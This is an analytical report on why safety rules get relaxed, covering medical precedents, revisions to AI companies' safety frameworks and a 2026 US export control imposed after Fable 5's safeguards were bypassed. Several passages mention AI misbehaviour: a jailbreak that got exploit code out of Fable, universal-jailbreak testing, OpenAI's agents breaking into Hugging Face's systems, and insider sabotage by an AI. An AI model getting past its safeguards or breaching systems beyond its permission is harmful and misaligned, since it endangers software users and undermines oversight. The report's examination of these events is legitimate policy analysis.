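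In January 2017 an expert panel sponsored by a US government institute recommended that most infants at the highest risk of peanut allergy start eating peanut at 4 to 6 months, after an allergy test if necessary. The reversal came 17 years after the original advice, but only about two years after the trial.

The LEAP trial does not show how many American children developed an allergy because of the 2000 advice, since that depends on how many families followed it and what they would have done otherwise. The trial also excluded infants who already had a strong reaction to peanut, for whom early feeding could be dangerous. Even so, its results are a reason not to assume that a precaution's only downsides are expense and inconvenience. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a cybersecurity block that leaves defenders with more unrepaired flaws, but nobody has tested that nearly as rigorously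 as LEAP tested early peanut feeding.

### Opioids

People can also drop a safety rule too soon, as doctors did with opioid painkillers. Doctors had long been reluctant to prescribe these drugs for chronic pain for fear of addiction. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick that seemed to show this fear was exaggerated. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid, and found only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it.

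The five-sentence letter described hospital patients and had no information about people who took opioids at home for months. Four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients is about 0.03 percent, but a search of hospital records might have missed addictions that developed or were discovered after patients left.

In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues published an analysis of how 608 later articles had used the letter. Inverse, a news site, reports that 439 of these used it to support the safety of opioid prescriptions, and that citations rose sharply after the long-acting opioid OxyContin was introduced in 1995. Nearly 500 of the citing articles, about four in five, did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*.

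The mistake is easy to repeat. Inverse itself summarized the letter as saying that patients with chronic pain were very unlikely to become addicted, although the letter was not about chronic pain. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Jick has said he regrets how people used the letter.

Leung and her colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about long-term treatment. In the *BMJ*, Becker likewise attributes part of the crisis to faulty reasoning and cognitive bias. Citation counts don't measure how many prescriptions the letter caused, and the letter was only one influence. Drug companies also promoted opioids heavily, and in 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, OxyContin's maker, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

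The threat model here was that patients who took opioids for a long time might become addicted. The letter covered a different and much safer situation, so it could not refute that threat model even if its numbers were correct. An AI company would make the same error if it cited a trial of novices using a 2025 chatbot as proof that experts could not misuse a 2026 one.

The correction then went too far in places. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US public health agency, advised doctors to be cautious about high opioid doses. Some states, insurers and pharmacies turned the suggested dose levels into strict limits, and some doctors cut off patients who had taken higher doses for years. The people who wrote the guideline warned against this use in 2019, and the CDC issued a more flexible version in 2022. But the CDC's revision could not by itself change the policies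 of organizations that had already copied the original numbers.

### What made the difference

| Case | Who produced the main evidence | Who could change the rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH scientists and outside specialists | NIH | 2 years to the first major relaxation, 6 to the 1982 version |
| Saccharin | Government, university and industry researchers | Congress for the label, and separate agencies for their own lists | 23 years to remove the label, 33 to remove it from the EPA's lists |
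| Peanuts | University researchers, partly funded by the US government | Medical bodies that issue advice | 8 years to withdraw the advice, 17 to reverse it |
| Opioids | Porter and Jick in 1980, then Leung and colleagues in 2017 | No single body, since the restraint was mostly medical custom | 37 years from the letter to the analysis of its citations |

The ease of changing a rule explains these differences better than the strength of the evidence does. Researchers understood the effect of saccharin in rats in more detail than the risks of most recombinant DNA experiments, yet the saccharin label lasted far longer. NIH could act on partial evidence because it controlled the guidelines and could relax them a little at a time. Removing the saccharin label required Congress to pass a law, and Congress had less reason to hurry.

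The peanut advice was easy to change, but for years nobody had run the experiment needed to test it. The LEAP trial had to follow each child until age five, and a review of older studies could not have replaced it. If the academy had arranged a trial when it issued the advice in 2000, it might have learned the answer several years earlier. An AI developer can avoid that delay by starting the relevant study the day it adopts a precaution.

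Individual doctors became less cautious about opioids as they read and heard that addiction was rare. The problem was that this change required no formal decision, so no committee had to ask whether the letter applied to their patients. A formal review can be slow, but it at least gives someone the job of reading the original evidence.

These four American episodes are famous partly because their outcomes were surprising, so they can't show how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary or how often people abandon them too soon. They are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong and of what made it easier or harder to fix.

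### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that the hazard in AI changes within months. K-12 was essentially the same organism in 1982 as in 1976, and saccharin is the same chemical today as in 1977, so researchers could spend years on a question and their answer would still apply. NIH's gradual approach depended on each finding staying true while the next one came in. In AI, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, and a study as long as LEAP would outlast many generations of models.

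The usual ways of overcoming inertia in safety rules are also riskier when the hazard changes quickly. A faster process would have removed saccharin's warning label sooner at little risk. For AI, a faster process could remove a safeguard just before a new model made it necessary. A decision to relax a safeguard therefore has to apply to particular models and lapse or come up for review when their successors arrive.

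AI safeguards also face opponents who can adapt, whereas the bacteria in a P2 laboratory don't deliberately try to get around the guidelines. People who want to misuse a chatbot can try thousands of jailbreaks and share the ones that work, so a safeguard may fail a month after passing its tests even if the model is unchanged.

AI also differs in who controls the evidence. Any competent laboratory could obtain K-12, saccharin or peanuts and repeat an experiment. Outside researchers often need an AI company's permission to test a model without its safeguards, and the company may have a commercial interest in the result. NIH also had a conflict of interest, but it did not control access to the bacteria.

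The older cases are a better guide to the parts of a threat model outside the AI system, such as how easily a virus spreads or how well DNA suppliers check their customers, because those parts change more slowly than chatbots.

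## How have AI companies revised their safety rules, and for what reasons?

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can change a rule without waiting for a legislature. They have done this often, but have seldom claimed that evidence refuted the threat model behind the rule. More often they have said that another safeguard would serve the same purpose, or that a commitment made little sense unless rivals made it too. Outsiders have to infer the real reason from what a company said, which rules it kept and when it acted.

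### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts, so it held back the full model and released a version about a twelfth of the size. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions while its staff and several universities looked for signs of danger.

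| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Samples of the text and a list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | A judgement based on ease of use, likely copies by others and signs of misuse so far |
| August | 774 million | In one group, 72 percent of people found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles |
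| November | 1.5 billion | Readers gave the text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model, and OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse |

The studies supported part of the threat model. People found the text believable, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. But nobody found attackers using the model in these ways. OpenAI had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing, and admitted that it could not know about every threat.

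Withholding the full-sized model had also become less useful. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of it, and the output of OpenAI's largest version was only slightly more convincing than that of the version it had already released. The reason for the full release is best described as a lack of evidence for the threat model. Nine months without known misuse could not refute the threat model, particularly since OpenAI's largest version was unavailable for nearly all of that time.

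OpenAI later used GPT-2 as an example of an outdated kind of caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought developers should learn how to make the next one safe by releasing the current one.

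Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected that this account of the history was wrong. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He thought that releasing GPT-2 in stages and sharing the lessons from each stage was the same gradual approach that OpenAI now recommended. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but denied that anyone could have known this at the time. He also worried that OpenAI was demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone who wanted to slow down.

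Brundage has the better argument about 2019. OpenAI could release GPT-2's weights at any time but could never recall them, and the nine-month delay did little damage. OpenAI also gave up its broader view that dangerous AI might arrive suddenly, but that view too is unsupported rather than refuted. Gradual progress so far makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to test for before releasing a model, since a very persuasive AI might swing elections or run propaganda campaigns. The second version, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI planned instead to use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and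 lobbying, and to watch for violations after release.

OpenAI's stated reason was therefore that another safeguard addressed the risk. The company had also adopted general criteria for which risks to track, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. An outside AI researcher, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the decision was reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to test before release and was a vaguer danger than a biological or chemical attack.

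Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

Goldman and Kahn mention no evidence from OpenAI that the risk was low, and the company's tests gave little reason to think so. In January 2025 it had reported that several of its models wrote more persuasive arguments than 80 to 90 percent of the people on a Reddit debating forum, and it classed this as a medium risk. That result gave OpenAI no reason to stop testing, though it didn't show that the models could swing an election.

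Terms of service are also weaker than a test before release in one respect, because they apply only once people are using a model, while a test can lead a company to hold the model back. They work best when the developer can see what users are doing. Four months after it dropped persuasion as a risk category, OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose use it cannot routinely monitor.

Other companies did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to their rules. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability threshold to its framework for models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In March 2026 Anthropic added preliminary risk levels for harmful manipulation to a separate document that it keeps for legal compliance. Both companies made these additions because their earlier rules left out something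 that newer models might be able to do.

Later research has made the capability part of the threat model more credible. In a 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it to use particular strategies increased it by as much as 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI outperformed debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

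Researchers can run experiments like these on an unreleased model, which undermines the argument that nobody can measure persuasion before release. The results don't establish the whole threat model, though, because volunteers in a study have agreed to pay attention, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience and keep it.

### OpenAI's other changes

Removing persuasion was one of many revisions OpenAI made to its framework that April. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two versions commitment by commitment and counted 42 substantive changes. Thirty weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, two strengthened one, and ten added new ones. OpenAI published a log of twelve changes, which omitted several that the paper counted.

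For example, the first version promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The second leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and the log omits this change. OpenAI gave no reason, so nobody outside the company can be confident why it made the change.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized another omission. The company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. According to Zhu, a footnote in the new version says that a model adapted from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards. OpenAI may have reasoned that a small adaptation rarely makes a harmless model dangerous. If OpenAI had confirmed this through thorough testing, it would have refuted the concern behind the requirement, but if it had only assumed this, its reason for dropping the requirement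 would be unsupported.

OpenAI announced its most disputed change, a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the clause as proof that competition governs its decisions. By OpenAI's own account, too, the reason for the clause is competition, although it loosens no requirements until the company uses it.

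In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The latest version in Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, is still the one from April 2025. So at that point OpenAI's public criteria for adding or dropping a risk were the same ones under which it had dropped persuasion.

### Anthropic's early revisions

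Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had picked the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and it no longer believed that a model with those abilities needed the stricter safeguards.

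This is close to a statement that the threat model was wrong. But Anthropic cited a change of judgement, not a particular experiment, so "unsupported" is the safer classification.

In the same update, Anthropic dropped a requirement to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. It reasoned that those models had not reached a dangerous level of ability, so a copy would not be dangerous either. This is a better example of refutation because, if the company's tests were right, a step that the threat model depends on did not hold for those models. Anthropic acknowledged that the requirement could still make sense for stronger ones.

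Anthropic also extended the time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well, and admitted it had finished its latest round three days late. Anthropic made the change mainly to save staff time, but the longer interval could still have improved safety if the tests became much better.

A smaller edit in May 2025 caused more controversy. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes security measures to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The policy had required these measures to stop theft by any employee except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all employees whom a state had compromised.

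Anthropic argued that its threat models did not call for protection against employees who might steal its model weights, and that few employees could do so anyway. One threat was that novices would make biological weapons, and the danger there comes from many users gaining access to an unguarded model. Anthropic considered a jailbreak that works on every question more likely to give them that access than theft. The other relevant threat was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stolen weights.

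Critics noticed that the edit came about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, and suspected that the company could not meet the old standard in time. They also disputed the argument for the edit. A thief might take the weights because they are valuable, and the weights could then spread to people who want weapons. Hackers often break into companies through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop insiders may struggle to stop outsiders. And a less careful developer would have reason to steal a model that can automate junior research.

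One reply to the critics was that a company learns more about a risk as the risk gets closer, and may honestly conclude that its original requirements were too strict. That is possible, but a last-minute change leaves outsiders no time to object before it takes effect.

Anthropic was in effect claiming that theft by insiders, a step in the threat model, adds too little danger to matter. It published an argument for this but no data, such as how many employees the exclusion covered, so its stated reason is best described as unsupported. If the critics were right about the deadline, the real reason was cost, but the public record doesn't show which reason was the real one.

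### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's existing security measures, and to delete the model's weights if necessary. Version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced these promises with narrower ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, ambiguous test results, such as those on biology, were little help in persuading other companies or governments to act. Second, politicians had turned against regulation and towards competition and economic growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require government help.

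In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.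 In April the company added a reminder that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

If rivals will soon have equally dangerous models, a pause by Anthropic alone prevents little of the harm. In the formula p × L × e > C, this means a low e, the share of the expected loss that a rule prevents. The argument is sound, but it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. OpenAI's competitor clause creates another problem. If each company may loosen its rules when another does, a single careless developer could lead the others to loosen theirs in turn.

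Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presents the change as a concession to the race between companies. It quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who campaigns for AI regulation. He said the companies had themselves to blame for the race because they had resisted turning their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic and Tegmark therefore agree that competition shaped the decision but disagree about whether the company had a better option.

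Anthropic abandoned safety rules because of cost or competition, and its policy provides the evidence. The policy still recommends that the whole industry have strong protections against the dangers those rules addressed, which would make little sense if Anthropic had stopped believing the dangers were real. The company also kept its existing biology safeguards.

Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. These additions may partly make up for the loss of the pause commitment by helping people find out how dangerous a model is, but they don't stop the company from building it, as a pause would have.

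### Thresholds that moved

Version 3.0 also raised the level of ability at which Anthropic's strictest measures for AI research apply. The old policy had a lower threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The new policy has only a much higher threshold for models that could double the speed of AI progress or, since April, replace the company's entire research staff.

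In part, Anthropic was moving the bar just as a model reached it. But it also dropped the lower threshold partly because another measure replaced it. Crossing that threshold had obliged Anthropic to explain how it was dealing with the risk of misaligned models, and the new risk reports cover that subject whether or not a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's remark about the difficulty of testing suggests that the effort required also played a part.

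The company then revised two thresholds again, in May and July 2026. Each time, it explained briefly that the new wording would better track the threat model of concern. Comparing Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with version 3.4 shows what this meant.

| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons: help from the model | It significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | It does work for which a well-resourced team would otherwise need one of a few hundred top specialists | Mostly harder to cross |
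| New weapons: size of the harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| New weapons: point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, if testers would otherwise compare it with newer tools |
| AI research: speed of progress | Twice the rate expected without AI's help | Twice that rate, and also twice the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | Harder to cross |
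| AI research: what follows | Progress could accelerate further | Progress seems likely to accelerate further | Harder to cross |

The revised threshold for new weapons is stricter in some ways and looser in others. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called the revision a clarification. It was more than that, because a model could meet the old threshold by significantly helping a team, a much lower bar than the new one of replacing a specialist the team could hardly hope to recruit. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Fable 5 and judged that the underlying model could not yet replace such specialists. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to judge whether the model could significantly help a team, and it might have reached a different conclusion.

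The practical effect was probably small, since Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 anyway. The new wording is also easier to test than "significantly help", which could mean almost anything, because testers can at least ask specialists whether a model does their job. The reason for the change is best described as outdated wording, although Anthropic hasn't said what it learned that made the old wording unsuitable.

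It explained the July change to the AI research threshold in more detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure of AI ability would rise by 6 points a year without AI's help, and that its fastest sustained rise before AI helped much was 10 points a year. If it rises by 12 points a year with AI's help, a model could cross the April threshold, because 12 is double the expected 6. Under the July wording, the measure would have to rise by 20 points a year, double the earlier 10, unless the model could replace the whole research staff.

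Anthropic argues that in a case like this one, AI is mostly making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so progress may continue at its usual pace. The threat model concerns runaway progress, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The reason for the revision is again outdated wording, since the old threshold covered cases that Anthropic no longer thought dangerous. The correction is reasonable if the slowdown lasts. But if the cause of the slowdown went away, for example because more computer chips became available, progress could speed up suddenly, and the revised threshold would have given no warning.

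By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4. Not all of its revisions that year loosened the rules. In April, for instance, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### How much companies disclose

Zhu measured how often AI companies make it possible to tell that a safety rule has changed, which readers must know before they can judge why. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 documents in all, and whatever each company had published about its revisions. He then studied twelve revisions by seven of the companies in detail, tracing 710 commitments.

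Zhu counted a commitment as materially changed if the company altered its scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what consequence followed. Rewording alone did not count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether the company's own account of the revision was enough to show a reader that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New | Not fully identified |
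|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
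| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to identify 64 percent of material changes under a strict reading. The figure is 30 percent under a lenient reading, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment without the direction of the change. About a third of the changes were therefore mentioned only by general type. Microsoft, for example, said that it was adjusting how often it would review its framework "to align with regulatory obligations", but not that it was moving from every six months to every twelve. Its stated reason was, in effect, that the old schedule was outdated because legal conditions had changed.

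Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but never mentioned or explained dropping a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five of its other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu checked one redline and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not fully identified. He left the redlined revisions out of the main figures, so the 64 percent does not describe Anthropic's usual practice.

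Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, a little under half of all material changes were weakenings. Counts can mislead in either direction, because one promise to pause may matter more than ten new promises to publish something.

Companies were also less open about weakening rules than about strengthening them. Under the strict reading, they failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore mentioned the general subject about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they were weakening a rule. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide the weakenings, since the staff who write these accounts may just be more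 interested in what they have added.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. He used Claude for the first pass, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries himself and accepted most of the rest after checking a sample of 45. Later he had Claude models repeat the work and re-examined the 249 entries where their coding differed from his. This left the strict figure almost unchanged but lowered the lenient one from 53 to 30 percent. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, their coding agreed with Zhu's on what had changed, but agreement on whether the company had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic makes Claude, so the study relied partly on a company's own product to assess that company's policies and those of its rivals.

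The result also depends on how finely Zhu divides each document. If he counts sections instead of single commitments, the strict figure falls to 49 percent and the lenient one to 20 percent. He doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, so we can't tell from his results whether they are unusually secretive. Companies do seem to leave out many changes, but the exact percentages seem uncertain.

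### Why a weaker rule can have a good reason

Zhu recorded the direction of each change but not the quality of the reason for it. He would count one removal whether a company dropped its block on biology answers because large trials had refuted the threat model or because it wanted to win customers. Some rules would get weaker even if companies revised them perfectly in response to evidence.

Zhu also records a weakening when a company loosens one part of a commitment and tightens another, even though such mixed changes are hard to call worse. They make up 54 of his 230 weakenings, and without them the share of weakenings falls from 75 to 70 percent. Anthropic's revision of its threshold for new weapons would probably be another mixed change, but he did not trace it.

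Even an obvious loosening of a safety rule may be defensible. Under its first framework, Meta would not release a model that posed a high risk. The second allows release if there is strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta's stated reason is that other safeguards address the danger. If they work, the old rule would have kept a useful model from people for no benefit, but if they fail, nothing would stop Meta from releasing a dangerous one. A reader would need the test results, not just the framework's wording, to tell whether the safeguards work.

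There is little reason to think that refuted threat models explain most of the weakening. Companies rarely claim to have refuted anything, and models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which is a reason to expect more safeguards. Some changes also make it harder to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example, but the next version refers only to "historical rates". The company said it had sharpened its definitions but gave no specific reason for deleting the number.

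What a company keeps after revising its safety rules can be a better guide to its reasons than what it announces. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion but kept its restrictions on political campaigning, which suggests it still saw a harm to prevent. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but still recommends strong protections for the industry. By contrast, when Anthropic stopped protecting its weaker models against distillation, it did not replace the old requirement, as one would expect if those models had nothing dangerous to copy.

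## Why did the US government restrict two Claude models and then reverse itself?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. It lifted the restriction 18 days later. The department did not publish its evidence or fully explain the reversal, so outsiders have to judge both decisions mainly from statements by people with a stake in the dispute.

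### From release to reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organizations that do defensive cybersecurity work. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. US and UK officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

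Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that the government acted after a 24-hour scramble. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it and stood to lose from a shutdown.

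On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the order also affected the US National Security Agency, which was using Mythos.

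Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed about 100 organizations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What the jailbreak showed

In the government's threat model, an attacker gets past Fable's safeguards, gains hacking ability he could not get elsewhere, and uses it in a serious cyberattack. Amazon's report was evidence for the first step, but the dispute was mostly about the second.

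David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When the company gave other models the same tasks, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, the demonstration added almost no risk.

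Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed with it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that, by all accounts, the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's staff had asked the model questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

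More than 100 experts went further in an open letter, arguing that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Anthropic disagrees, saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, which is why it put such strong safeguards on Fable.

The government's testers may also have been reassured. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it concerns the safeguards in general, not the seriousness of Amazon's finding. Rasser wrote in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

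The government's side has a reasonable argument that Anthropic's comparison doesn't address. Anthropic's safeguards had failed to block requests that the company meant them to block. A technique that gets requests for easy-to-find flaws past the classifier might also work for harder ones, even if weaker models can find the easy ones. To check, testers would have to use the same technique to ask Fable for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

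Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It says the requests that got through fell within the classifier's safety margin, where the classifier blocks work that is probably harmless. But Anthropic didn't publish the attempts that would let outsiders check this.

A later independent test was somewhat reassuring. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that it found none for Fable 5, but found one for Grok 4.5, a rival model, at a cost of about $58. However, FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and a narrower jailbreak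 could still be dangerous.

If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, it refutes the claim that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers something new. The broader claim, that people could use the technique to reach Mythos-level abilities, is unsupported.

### Whether something else lay behind the order

The order didn't fit the stated threat well. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the order restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access to the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked in Fable. Officials may have been worried about foreign access more generally, or they may have used the quickest tool they had.

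The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the exploit. That concern would explain the focus on foreigners, but the claim comes from anonymous sources and nobody has confirmed it.

Others suspected retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In August a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a different department issued that label,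 so we can't infer from the ruling why Commerce acted.

The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against a purely personal motive. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. That request was much milder than an order to cut off existing users, but it suggests officials were worried about powerful models from more than one company.

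### An order that needed no public evidence

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

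*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it says using those grounds to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented.

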